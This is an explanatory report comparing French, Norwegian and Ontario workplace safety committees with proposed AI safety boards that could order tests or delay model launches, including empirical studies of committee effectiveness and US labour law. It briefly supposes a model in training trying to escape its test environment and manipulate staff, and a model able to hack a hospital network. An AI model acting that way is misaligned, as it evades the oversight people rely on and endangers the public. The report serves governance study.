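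The employer pays the expert's full cost if the committee makes the appointment because of a serious risk. For new technology or a major project, the employer pays 80% and the committee pays the rest from its operating budget. If that budget is too small, the employer normally pays everything, unless the committee has moved surplus money into its social and cultural activities in the previous three years. The 20% share gives staff a reason not to request unnecessary studies.

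The employer must give the expert free access to the company's premises and supply the information the job requires. According to INRS, the employer cannot withhold a document on the grounds that it is confidential, since the expert is bound to secrecy. The expert has three days after appointment to request further information, and the employer has five days to answer. An employer who physically keeps the expert out can be prosecuted.

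A French committee chooses who investigates, whereas under Norway's measurement rule the employer carries out the test that the committee ordered. An outside expert can find design flaws in a company's own test that staff members might never notice. OpenAI's directors would benefit from a similar right to appoint an expert. However, French law does not give the committee or its expert a general power to make the employer run a new test, and management decides what to do about the expert's report.

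### Contesting the expert in court

An employer can ask a judge to cancel the expert's appointment on the grounds that the study is unnecessary. It can also challenge the choice of expert or the study's expected cost, scope or duration. The employer has ten days to go to court under Article R2315-49 of the French Labour Code, and the judge then has ten days to rule under Article L2315-86. There is no ordinary appeal, but either side has another ten days to take the case to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, under Article R2315-50.

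Under the legal deadlines, a dispute over whether the study is needed should end within about three weeks of the committee's vote. CMS's *Le droit à expertise du comité social et économique*, an analysis by a business law firm, warned that judges might find it very hard to rule within their ten days, and they do. Managers of GE Vernova's gas turbine business in Belfort sued on 27 November 2025 over an expert appointed to study a plan to cut 42 jobs. They lost seven weeks later, on 15 January 2026. Le Trois' *General Electric : le tribunal approuve la demande d'expertise des syndicats* reports that the first voluntary departures under the plan began the same day. At Konbini, a digital media company, the committee voted for an expert in October 2024 and the court in Paris ruled in March 2025, according to the Cour de cassation. A ruling made after the deadline is still valid, as the Cour de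 cassation decided under an earlier version of the law in a case that Le Droit Ouvrier (2018) reproduces.

If the employer sues over the expert's appointment, the appointment is suspended until the judgment. In the coding-model example, a clause like this let the company appeal on Thursday and launch the next morning. French law partly closes that loophole for new technology, because the committee has a right to give its opinion before the technology is introduced, and the employer cannot go ahead during this consultation. A lawsuit over the expert also pauses the time limit for the consultation, so an employer who sues has to wait longer.

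This protection does not cover every case. When the committee appoints an expert because of a serious existing risk, there may be no consultation to delay anything, and a lawsuit only postpones the study. Employers can also deny that they had to consult the committee, and most of the disputes over AI have been about this.

A French committee can delay a project but cannot veto it. It normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none by then, its opinion legally counts as negative, and the employer can still go ahead.

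### The rulings on AI tools

The court in Nanterre, near Paris, made the first of these rulings on 14 February 2025. A company wanted to try out several AI applications and had not consulted its committee. According to the law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), management opened a consultation only after the committee had asked repeatedly and gone to court. By then, staff were already using some of the tools.

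The judge rejected the company's description of this as a pilot phase, because some of the applications had been in use for several months. There is a reasonable case for consulting staff after a trial, when everyone knows more about the tool, but CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* explains that the court regarded this as a first implementation that had gone beyond a simple experiment. The court suspended the tools until the consultation was over, and Mondaq reports that the company also had to pay a penalty.

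In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended a press group's use of generative AI for the same reason. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, it was the first court to base such a decision expressly on the introduction of new technology. The Paris Court of Appeal ruled similarly on 21 May 2026 against a specialist media company whose journalists could use an in-house assistant to transcribe recordings, correct texts and suggest headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court held that a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere. It did not matter that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative.

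Employers have also won such cases. A committee in Paris appointed an expert to examine a trial of Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, and on 10 February 2026 the court cancelled the appointment. The trial was voluntary and would last four months, and the employer had not yet decided to adopt the tool. The court also found little effect on working conditions and only hypothetical health risks. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* supports the decision but accepts that a committee could demand a consultation if a trial went on so long that adoption was effectively already decided.

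These two lines of cases offer an answer to when a trial counts as deployment, which the Bing test in India left open. French judges look at how long the trial lasts, whether people can decline to take part, and whether the company has in effect already decided. The users in India did not know which model they were talking to, so they could hardly have declined it.

Courts have also ruled on when an updated tool requires a new consultation. In September 2025 a Paris court found that a new version of a human resources chatbot did not require one, because neither the technology nor the features had changed in a way likely to affect staff. In January 2026 the Nanterre court found that consultation was required for two programs that were to replace an older one at the technology company CS Group France. The central committee had asked for a consultation, an expert and a pause the previous September,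 and sued in November, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). The company then held back the programs until the ruling.

The new programs did little more than the older one, which already used AI, but the company planned to extend them from two business units to all its staff and to use their data in annual reviews. Mondaq's *CSE et déploiement d'outils IA* reports that the court ordered a consultation, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* observes that the judge gave more weight to the tools' effects than to their technical novelty, and considers some of the reasoning in this series of rulings legally debatable. Focusing on effects still makes sense for an AI safety board, because a minor update can connect a known model to far more people or more sensitive data.

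The ruling that comes closest to ordering a safety test was made by the Créteil court on 15 September 2026. Gisi, which publishes trade magazines such as L'Usine nouvelle, planned to cut eight sub-editors' jobs because it estimated that AI could do 70% of their tasks. Its workplace committee sued, and the court suspended the plan until the company had carried out full tests. The committee needed a court ruling to obtain the tests and the delay. AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* reports that the judges saw a serious risk to the physical and mental health of several groups of staff without a trial under real working conditions. Management reserved the right to appeal but said it would continue testing by producing complete issues.

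### Workers and the public

The Gisi tests are meant to show whether the remaining journalists can cope with the workload, not whether the AI misleads readers. Norwegian committees have the same limit, because they can order improvements only to protect employees' life or health, and measurements only of the working environment. In France, according to CMS, a company has to consult its committee only on projects that affect its staff.

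Suppose the developer of the coding model had offices in Oslo and Paris. The Norwegian committee could order measurements of noise in a server room, or perhaps an examination of how reading disturbing model outputs all day affects staff. The French committee could appoint an expert if the company gave the model to its own programmers and changed how they worked. Neither committee could demand the three-week test of whether the model can break into a hospital's network, because the people at risk would be the hospital's patients rather than the developer's employees.

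Adapting the Norwegian rule to AI would therefore take more than replacing "employees" with "the public". Paint-shop workers have a strong reason to insist on an air test because they breathe the air. Employees of an AI developer face roughly the same danger from a released model as everyone else, and many own shares that may gain value from a launch. Elected staff members might still be more willing than managers to order a test, but they would have less personally at stake than the workers Norway had in mind when it designed its committees. The inspectorate would also need different skills. The Labour Inspection Authority can judge whether a factory needs to measure solvent vapour, but a dispute over the coding model would need officials who can judge whether a three-week hacking test would be useful.

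## Ontario's joint committees, and whether such committees reduce injuries

In Ontario, a joint workplace safety committee can only recommend a safety test, but two of its members acting together can stop dangerous work. Researchers in Canada, Britain and the United States have found fewer injuries at some workplaces with active joint committees, but little reliable evidence that having a committee is enough by itself to make a workplace safer.

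### How an Ontario committee works

Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) requires a joint committee at most workplaces that regularly employ 20 or more workers. Smaller workplaces need one if they use certain hazardous substances, and the labour minister can order one at any workplace. Otherwise, workers at a site with 6 to 19 people choose a single safety representative.

A committee has at least two members, or at least four if the workplace has 50 or more workers. At least half must be workers without managerial duties, and the workers or their union select them. The employer picks the rest from its managers. Each side chooses a co-chair. The Act gives neither co-chair a casting vote, which Norway uses to settle ties.

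The committee meets at least every three months, and a worker member normally inspects the workplace every month. The employer pays members for this time. Anyone who knowingly obstructs a member or gives a member false information commits an offence. Under a similar rule, an OpenAI manager who told the directors that GPT-4 features had passed a safety review, knowing they had not, would have broken the law.

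At least one member representing workers and one representing management must normally be "certified". According to a Government of Ontario guide, these members take a general safety course, then training on at least six hazards at their workplace, and a refresher every three years. Only certified members can use the power to stop work.

The committee usually acts by sending the employer written recommendations. The employer must respond in writing within 21 days, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for those it rejects. If the members try in good faith to agree on a recommendation and fail, either co-chair can send one alone. Ontario added this right in 2012, and it prevents managers on the committee from blocking a proposal before the employer has to answer it.

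The employer can still refuse, and the government's guide calls the committee "an advisory body". A written refusal is still useful because it shows an inspector that the employer knew about the hazard and why it did nothing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no published right to a written answer. The deadline for replying would not help in the example of the coding model, however, because the employer could take three weeks to reply, as long as the test itself would take, and the model would launch on Friday.

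### The committee's part in testing

Ontario employers must consult the committee on how they plan to test for hazards such as dust, fumes and noise, and must give it information about the testing strategy. The worker members choose one of themselves who may attend the beginning of a test if that person decides they need to be there to make sure that the procedures and results are valid.

This right is modest but practical. A worker who knows the paint shop can object if the technician puts the air sampler beside an open door, or comes on a day when nobody is spraying. The final report might not mention either fact. At an AI developer, someone with the same right could notice that the testing team had dropped the hardest hacking tasks.

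Unlike a Norwegian committee, an Ontario committee cannot order the test itself, but a government inspector can require the employer to have a test done at its own expense, by someone with qualifications that the inspector specifies. For machinery, the inspector can require a test by an engineer and forbid anyone to use the machine until the test has taken place. That clause does not require the inspector to find a breach of the law first. It combines a power to require tests with a power to delay, which is what the safety board in the coding-model example needed.

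An Ontario committee that wants a test can recommend it to the employer, wait for an answer and, if the employer refuses, go to an inspector. If the inspector also refuses to order the test, a worker or a union can appeal, because the Act treats a refusal to make an order as an order.

### Stopping dangerous work

Ontario made committees mandatory in many workplaces in 1978 but introduced certified members, with the right to stop work, only in 1990, according to *Work in a Safer Generation*, WOHIS's history of the legislation. They can use this right only in "dangerous circumstances", which means that someone is breaking the Act or its regulations, the breach endangers a worker, and any delay in dealing with it could seriously endanger a worker.

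The usual procedure needs both sides of the committee:

1. A certified member who has reason to believe that such a danger exists asks a supervisor to investigate. The supervisor must do so promptly, with the member present.
2. If the member thinks the danger remains, they can ask a certified member from the other side to investigate with them.
3. If both find that the danger exists, they can direct the employer to stop the work or stop using a machine or part of the workplace. The employer must comply immediately.
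4. If they disagree, either can call an inspector, who investigates and gives a written decision.
5. Once the employer has dealt with the danger, it can ask for permission to restart. The two members can cancel their direction jointly, or an inspector can cancel it.

Suppose a worker member sees a metal press running without its guard, but the management member thinks it is safe enough. The two-member procedure does not stop the press while they wait for the inspector. The operator can still refuse to use the press if they have reason to believe it is likely to endanger them or another worker. Until the inspector decides on an unresolved refusal, the employer may assign someone else to the press only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it, with a worker representative present.

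A certified member can act alone only if the employer has agreed to this in writing or the Ontario Labour Relations Board, a tribunal for workplace disputes, has imposed it. A certified member or an inspector can apply to the tribunal. Before imposing it, the tribunal must find that the two-member procedure will not protect workers from serious risk, and it considers whether the employer has failed to protect its workers before. The tribunal can also recommend that the minister assign an inspector to the workplace, even full-time, and the employer then pays the inspector's wages.

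Where a member can act alone, the employer must stop the work before investigating. If the member and the employer still disagree about the danger, either can call an inspector. The member's power is close to that of a Norwegian safety representative, except that Ontario also requires a breach of the law. An AI developer could adopt the voluntary version without waiting for legislation.

If a certified member uses this power, or fails to use it, recklessly or in bad faith, an employer, a worker or a union representative has 30 days to complain to the tribunal, which can take away the member's certification. If a worker complains of being dismissed or otherwise punished for following the Act, the employer has to prove that it did not act for that reason.

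The two powers compare as follows:

| | Recommending a change | Stopping work |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The committee, or either co-chair if it cannot agree | Two certified members, one from each side; at some employers, one alone |
| When | Whenever workers' health or safety could improve | When a breach of the law could seriously endanger a worker if anyone delays |
| What the employer must do | Answer in writing within 21 days | Stop immediately |
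| Who can set it aside | The employer, with reasons | The certified members who gave the direction, or an inspector |

The Canadian union CUPE has complained that joint committees have "no power except to make recommendations to management". In Ontario, certified members also have a power to stop work, but the complaint is fair when a committee wants a test that the employer does not. The coding model broke no rule, so a safety board with Ontario's power to stop work could not have used it and could only have sent a recommendation.

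### Appealing an inspector's order

An inspector who finds that a breach of the law endangers a worker can order work to stop until an inspector lifts the order. An employer that has fixed the problem can restart before the inspector returns only if a worker member of the committee or a safety representative tells an inspector that, in their opinion, the employer has complied. The workers' side can therefore delay a restart by withholding that opinion.

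Employers, workers and unions have 30 days to appeal an inspector's order to the Labour Relations Board. The Board can first have one of its officers try to settle the case. It then normally holds a hearing, though it can decide after consulting the parties less formally. It has all the powers of an inspector and can confirm the order, cancel it or replace it. Its decision is final unless it chooses to reconsider.

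Filing an appeal does not suspend the order, but the tribunal can suspend it while it considers the case. In the version of the coding-model example with a statutory committee, the launch date depended on whether an appeal suspends the order. Under Ontario's rule, a company that appealed on Thursday would also have to persuade the tribunal to suspend the order before it could launch on Friday.

### What happened when researchers counted injuries

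The best-known figures come from Britain. Reilly et al. (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 national workplace survey to compare 432 private manufacturing plants. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone. With size, industry and other factors held constant, plants with a safety committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 if unions appointed all the employee members, and 4.9 fewer if unions appointed none.

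British safety authorities cited the study as evidence that plants with union safety committees had half as many injuries. One official statement put their injury rate at half the average, but the study's comparison was with plants where management decided alone. The average in manufacturing was 5.3 per 1,000, only slightly above the 4.9 that the study implies for plants with a fully union-appointed committee. The TUC, the British union federation, still lists the research as evidence in *The Union Effect*.

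Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, rebuilt the analysis step by step and could not reproduce the result. The original model had 42 variables for 432 plants, and two of its eight types of safety arrangement covered only 13 plants each. In a nearly identical sample of 436 plants, the estimated injury rate where management alone handled health and safety was 5.1 instead of 10.6, and the effects of both types of committee were no longer statistically significant.

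Nichols and colleagues then merged all the joint arrangements into one group, which left fewer variables. The estimated rates were 2.9 injuries per 1,000 with a joint arrangement and 3.4 without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In data from 1998, the difference was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3, but it widened to 26 against 36 after a correction for committees not appearing at random. The researchers concluded only that companies should not leave safety to management alone.

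An earlier American study also found no effect from merely having a committee. For *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees*, Boden, Hall and colleagues wrote to 290 large Massachusetts manufacturers in 1981, and 127 replied. Among the 74 unionised firms, those with a joint committee did no better than those without one on two measures from government inspections, workers' complaints and serious safety violations per hour of inspection. The researchers could not get enough injury records, so the study does not show whether committees reduced injuries. Firms with weak safety programmes may also have been less likely to reply.

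They then interviewed managers and union members at 13 firms with joint committees. Firms whose committee members considered the committee effective had fewer complaints and fewer serious violations. With so few firms, this result is only suggestive, and members may rate their committee as effective because the plant is already safe.

The main Ontario study, *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996), followed firms from 1976 to 1989, which allowed it to compare accident rates before and after committees became compulsory. It used compensation records of accidents that kept people off work. Accident rates fell significantly where managers and workers had some sympathy for running safety together, but compulsory committees appear to have had little effect where either side resisted.

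This evidence is fairly encouraging about joint committees but rather discouraging about imposing them on unwilling managers. It is also hard to rule out that managers who welcome a committee would have reduced accidents anyway, because of their own attitude rather than the law.

In Pennsylvania, employers with a certified joint committee get a 5% discount on their workers' compensation insurance. A RAND Corporation study found that injury rates at these firms did not fall more than at other firms, according to *Safety committees see mixed success* in Safety and Health Magazine. Firms chose whether to take part, and some may have wanted the discount more than the committee.

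### Why firms with committees differ from other firms

The Pennsylvania figures show that a simple comparison can be misleading. According to Ergoweb, participating firms had 2.6 lost-time injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, against 0.9 at other firms. The committees are unlikely to have caused the higher rate. Participants were mainly large companies in blue-collar industries, and firms with very low injury rates seldom set up a committee.

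Unions create a similar problem, because workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to join one. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. A researcher who ignores where unions form may miss that reduction. Tasiran, Nichols and Walters (2007), in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*, point out that some studies have even appeared to link unions with danger rather than safety.

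The bias can also run the other way and make committees look more effective than they are. Watchman (1994), in *Safe and Sound*, argues for compulsory committees by comparing two poultry plants in North Carolina. One had a committee of five workers and five managers, which ran fire drills and checked that the exits were open. The other had no committee, no fire alarm and locked doors, and a fire there killed 25 people in 1991. But the safer plant also had a union contract, which required the committee. The other plant's owner later pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and an employer who locked the fire exits might well have ignored a committee's request to unlock them.

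Committees can also change how many injuries are recorded, because workers who trust a committee may report injuries they would once have kept quiet about. Another team's analysis of the 1998 British survey, which Nichols and colleagues describe, found more reported injuries and illnesses where joint arrangements existed. That could mean that the committees did harm, that dangerous workplaces were more likely to set them up, or that people had become more likely to report injuries and illnesses.

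The same effect is likely at AI developers. If a company gives its safety board more power and reported incidents double the next year, the models may have become more dangerous, or staff may be reporting a larger share of the incidents that occur.

### What effective committees have in common

A 2013 review led by Annalee Yassi brought together much of this research. The University of British Columbia describes it as a "realist" review of 31 studies, meaning that it looked for the conditions under which committees work instead of calculating an average effect. The conditions it identified included adequate information and education. According to WorkSafeBC's *The Effectiveness of Joint Health and Safety Committees*, the review was meant to help write a practical guide for committees. A review of this kind suits that purpose, but it cannot be used to estimate how many injuries a typical committee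 prevents, and it is subject to the weaknesses of the studies it covers.

The evidence on training is mixed. *The Design and Evaluation of a Joint Health and Safety Committee Education Program* (Ostry and Yassi, 2004) evaluated a one-day course for health-care committee members in British Columbia. Among the 617 people interviewed, the share who gave a high score to their committee's understanding of its role rose from about 23% to 73%. But they were recalling events from 7 to 15 months earlier, the survey did not include former committee members, and the interviews did not measure injuries. British Columbia had required committees since 1977, yet its health-care workers still had an injury rate 54% above the provincial average in 1998.

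Morse, Bracker and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees*, surveyed 380 committee members at 176 manufacturers in Connecticut, where the law requires committees at firms with 25 or more employees. Injury rates had no significant connection with how highly members rated their own training or with the ratio of workers to managers on the committee. Workplaces that corrected problems faster had fewer injuries, as did those whose committees planned safety training for all staff. Morse and colleagues also note that in Pennsylvania, firms that trained their committee members and prepared an agenda had lower injury rates, even though the programme as a whole showed no benefit.

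In the survey, workplaces tended to have higher injury rates the further apart managers and hourly workers on the committee were in rating safety. The survey cannot show which came first, since a run of accidents could easily cause the disagreement. The gap is still a useful warning sign, and it is easy to measure. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could anonymously ask managers and safety engineers the same few questions every quarter and look into any model on which their answers differed widely.

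In Massachusetts, committees that members considered effective tended to be at firms where the same people described management as committed to safety. These committees also had livelier meetings that covered more topics, such as accident data and air monitoring. The number of members and how often they met made no detectable difference.

Union support appears to help mainly by bringing in government enforcement. In *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?*, Weil (1999) compared inspection records from the two years before and after Oregon made committees compulsory in 1991. Enforcement of safety law became considerably stronger at unionised workplaces but only slightly stronger at others. The study shows that unionised workplaces made more use of the new system, but it did not measure injuries, so it does not show that they became safer.

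A review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty, according to the institute's *At Work*. The possibility of an inspection alone had less effect. If that is right, a committee that can call an inspector is much more effective when employers have seen inspectors impose penalties. Most internal safety boards at AI developers have no comparable inspector to call.

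Almost none of this research tests the powers that matter most for AI developers' safety boards. The Ontario data end in 1989, before certified members could stop work. At nine of the 13 Massachusetts firms, at least one person said the committee could only make suggestions. Some of the other committees had powers such as ordering air monitoring or controlling a safety budget. Members tended to see their committee as more effective when it had more powers, but the sample is so small that this pattern could easily be due to chance.

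The studies are therefore more relevant to advisory groups, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, than to a board that could order a test against management's wishes. Repeating them on AI developers can't settle the question, because there are few such companies and the accidents they most need to prevent are rare. Researchers could instead measure something more common, such as how long management takes to act on a safety board's recommendation, if the companies published the dates.

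## Proposed boards whose decisions would bind management

Researchers have designed several safety boards that could hold back a model against management's wishes. Depending on the design, the board's power would come from a contract, the company's directors or an act of Congress. American labour law complicates any board that includes ordinary employees. Under that law, a staff committee that only makes proposals can face more legal risk than one that makes the decisions itself.

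### An advisory vote at Axon

The outside ethics board at Axon, the taser maker, lasted three years. Axon's directors appointed the first members, according to Schuett and colleagues. The board held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to sell the technology.

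In the spring of 2022, Axon's board considered a small police trial of a drone carrying a taser, for use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted eight to four against the trial, according to the statement nine members published when they later resigned. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company what controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, Axon announced a much bigger plan to put taser drones in schools, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had not reviewed the plan, and before the announcement members had pleaded with the company to pull back. Within days, chief executive Rick Smith paused the project and the nine members resigned. Axon does not appear to have put such drones in schools since.

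The public dispute probably did more than the vote to stop the drones. But Smith could lift the pause without asking anyone, and the members who resigned could no longer see what the company did next. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

Even a binding vote might not have stopped Axon, because the board had voted on a police trial and Axon could have argued that drones in schools were a different project. The board would also have needed the right to decide which projects it reviewed, which the Deployment Safety Board lacked too.

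### A contract with an outside board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The legal structure largely determines whether the board can bind the company. An internal board's decisions are very hard to enforce, but an external board can be a separate legal entity, and the company can agree by contract to follow its decisions.

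The only ethics board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 it had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Meta paid several years of funding into a trust in advance, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome decision by cutting its budget. However, delaying a model can cost a developer far more than restoring a deleted post costs Meta. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful board.

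A company can also break a contract and launch anyway. Suppose an outside board orders the three-week test of the coding model from the earlier example. The contract sets a $10 million penalty for disobeying, and management expects a late launch to cost $50 million. The company could launch on Friday, pay the penalty and still be $40 million better off. A larger penalty would help, but American courts often refuse to enforce one that is far above the other side's actual loss, and the board would lose almost nothing. The board could ask a court to order the company to wait, but it would need that order by Friday.

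The board could also commission its own test from an outside firm, if the contract gave it the money and access to the model. This is probably the more useful power, because the company would not have to agree that a test was needed.

### Auditors who report to the directors

The internal audit function that Schuett proposes would tell the directors how far they can trust management's reports, but it would not decide on releases. The auditors could examine how staff choose which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge interpretations that seem too optimistic. They could also check whether the company really follows its safety framework or only completes the formal steps.

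In the coding-model example, an auditor might find that the testing team had dropped the hardest tasks to save time. The auditor would tell the directors, who could order the three-week test even if management objected. The weakness is that auditors can only persuade, so directors who want the launch can decline to act on the report.

Schuett accepts that audits could slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. These delays should shrink over time, because correcting a method for one model also corrects it for the next.

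### A board for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to control how a developer uses its own models. The report was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

Before other staff could use a highly advanced model, an Internal Deployment Team of employees would test it, add safeguards, and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and make the final decision on whether to allow that use. It could ask for more tests or bring in outside experts first. If the board approved the model, it would also write the rules on who could use it and for what, and only then would the team open access.

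The model would stay locked while the board waits for a test. At OpenAI, by contrast, management can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's opinion. After approval, the overseeing board would regularly check who was using the model and how. But the team would test a model before the board rules on it, so the design does not cover dangers that arise during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

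Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees as board members because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that raise national security concerns, the members could be government officials. The company would appoint the outside experts, however, and the proposal includes no way for managers or researchers to appeal the board's decisions. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on who can overrule or disband the board, and cite what happened to OpenAI's former directors as a warning.

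### A pause that any engineer can start

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over development of the most powerful AI and runs it as a single project, but takes no position on whether the government should do this. Much of the design could work inside a company.

Suppose a junior engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. The engineer calls a designated contact, who halts the run without asking anyone else. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and whoever is on duty does not interact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the teams that check compliance and monitor risk. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official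 a few hours later. If nobody has resolved the problem by then, the board decides whether to resume the run.

Toyota uses the same idea in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The main danger is that somebody might halt a run to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour limits the damage. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

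The board would also have to approve each major step, including the start of training, internal use, and any extra access for the model. The technical team would have to present a safety case, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If four of five members had to agree, any two could hold a model back until they had seen another test, whereas two directors in the Delaware example could only force a meeting.

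Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their objection to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and they could appeal the panel's decision. This procedure is modeled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress would give the board its powers by law, so the project's managers could not take them away.

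| Design | Who could require a test | Who could object | Who would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside board under contract (Schuett and colleagues) | The board, if the contract says so | The company | The company's directors, if the contract allows an override; otherwise a court |
| Internal audit (Schuett) | The directors, on the auditors' advice | Management | The directors |
| Overseeing board for internal use (Stix and colleagues) | The overseeing board | Nobody has a stated right to | The overseeing board |
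| Board of a government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | The board, by withholding approval or setting reporting rules | Technical teams; dissenting staff through a panel | The board; the panel and an appeal for dissents |

### Elected members and staff pressure

None of these designs lets employees elect the board. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, the law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board, though the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair, who breaks ties. An American developer could give its staff a special share with the right to elect directors, like the one Anthropic's trust holds. A director elected that way could vote on a safety committee like any other director. No large AI developer is known to have tried this.

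Staff have mostly relied on informal pressure. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times describes AI workers urging their top executives to pause development. That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants "stronger safeguards" and aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". The coalition is not known to have asked for seats on a safety board.

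Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. The timing suggests that staff pressure helped, but Amodei may already have been receptive. In July, he and senior staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a joint statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

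A conditional pledge would strengthen such requests. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the leading developers promise the same. No researcher would have to stop alone, and no company would lose all its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. Such a pledge could slow the whole industry, but it is much too broad a measure for securing a three-week test of one model.

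A union is another possibility. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Google DeepMind's British staff held a ballot in April 2026 in which 98% supported collective representation. Legal recognition in Britain would give a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which models the company releases.

Elected staff might also not be more cautious than management. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one contributor argued that workers without stock options share the risks of AI but few of the profits. Many employees of the leading developers do own shares, however. Another contributor had talked to employees at major developers and thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. Neither contributor offered survey data. A company could check its own employees' views with an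 inexpensive anonymous poll before giving them a vote.

### American limits on staff committees

An American company that sets up a staff safety committee could break labour law without meaning to. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in its affairs or support it financially. Congress wrote this rule in 1935 to stop companies from keeping out independent unions by creating ones they controlled. The Act defines a labour organisation so broadly that a committee can qualify if employees take part in it and it exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

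The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied this definition in *Electromation* (1992). A non-union manufacturer in Indiana had set up committees of workers and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism and pay. The agency ruled that the company had created and dominated labour organisations, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994.

*DuPont* (1993) is closer to safety boards. The chemical company had six safety committees and a fitness committee at a unionised plant in New Jersey. They decided by consensus, so the managers on them could block any proposal. The agency found these committees unlawful too. It said a committee "deals with" an employer if there is a pattern of employees making proposals and management accepting or rejecting them. Committees are allowed to brainstorm, share information, or decide matters themselves by majority vote with managers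 in the minority.

A company therefore runs less risk under section 8(a)(2) if it gives a staff committee real power. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the agency accepted employee committees at a Texas can factory, including one on safety, because the company had delegated managerial authority to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes proposals that management accepts or rejects. That arrangement is riskier, but section 8(a)(2) probably doesn't apply to the group, because the Act covers working conditions and a model's danger to the public is not normally one of them.

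That protection could weaken if a committee also took up staff matters, such as retaliation against people who raise concerns or the effect of disturbing model outputs on testers. The usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, so a developer could lose its safety board over a side issue. It could reduce this risk by keeping staff matters off the committee's agenda.

The members' jobs also matter, because the Act does not count supervisors as employees. A supervisor uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or responsibly direct others, to assign them work, or to effectively recommend such actions. The head of a research team who decides on hiring would normally be a supervisor, whatever their title, but an engineer who only runs tests would not. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who help make company policy. The Supreme Court put the professors at Yeshiva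 University in this group in 1980 because they largely ran its academic affairs.

A committee made up entirely of supervisors and managers is not a labour organisation, so section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act does not apply to it. But its members lack the Act's protection against retaliation. An engineer who gained a binding vote on releases might become a managerial employee and lose that protection, just when conflict with the chief executive became most likely. The company could make up for this by promising in members' contracts not to dismiss them over a vote.

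A group that employees start themselves, without the company's money or direction, avoids employer domination. The Act also protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It is less clear whether the Act protects a campaign that is only about danger to the public.

### Delay while rivals advance

A developer that waits may fall behind its competitors. The Irish Times reports that American companies worry about this because Chinese start-ups have built competitive models, and that they also fear antitrust trouble if they agree to slow down together. A binding board at one company would not remove the competitive pressure or the antitrust risk.

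The objection is strong against a pause of many months but much weaker against the three-week test. Amodei described leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-week delay is a real disadvantage but seldom a decisive one. A company could limit the disadvantage by adapting Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for pauses so that the safety board could delay a model for three weeks on its own authority but would need the directors' agreement for any longer delay.

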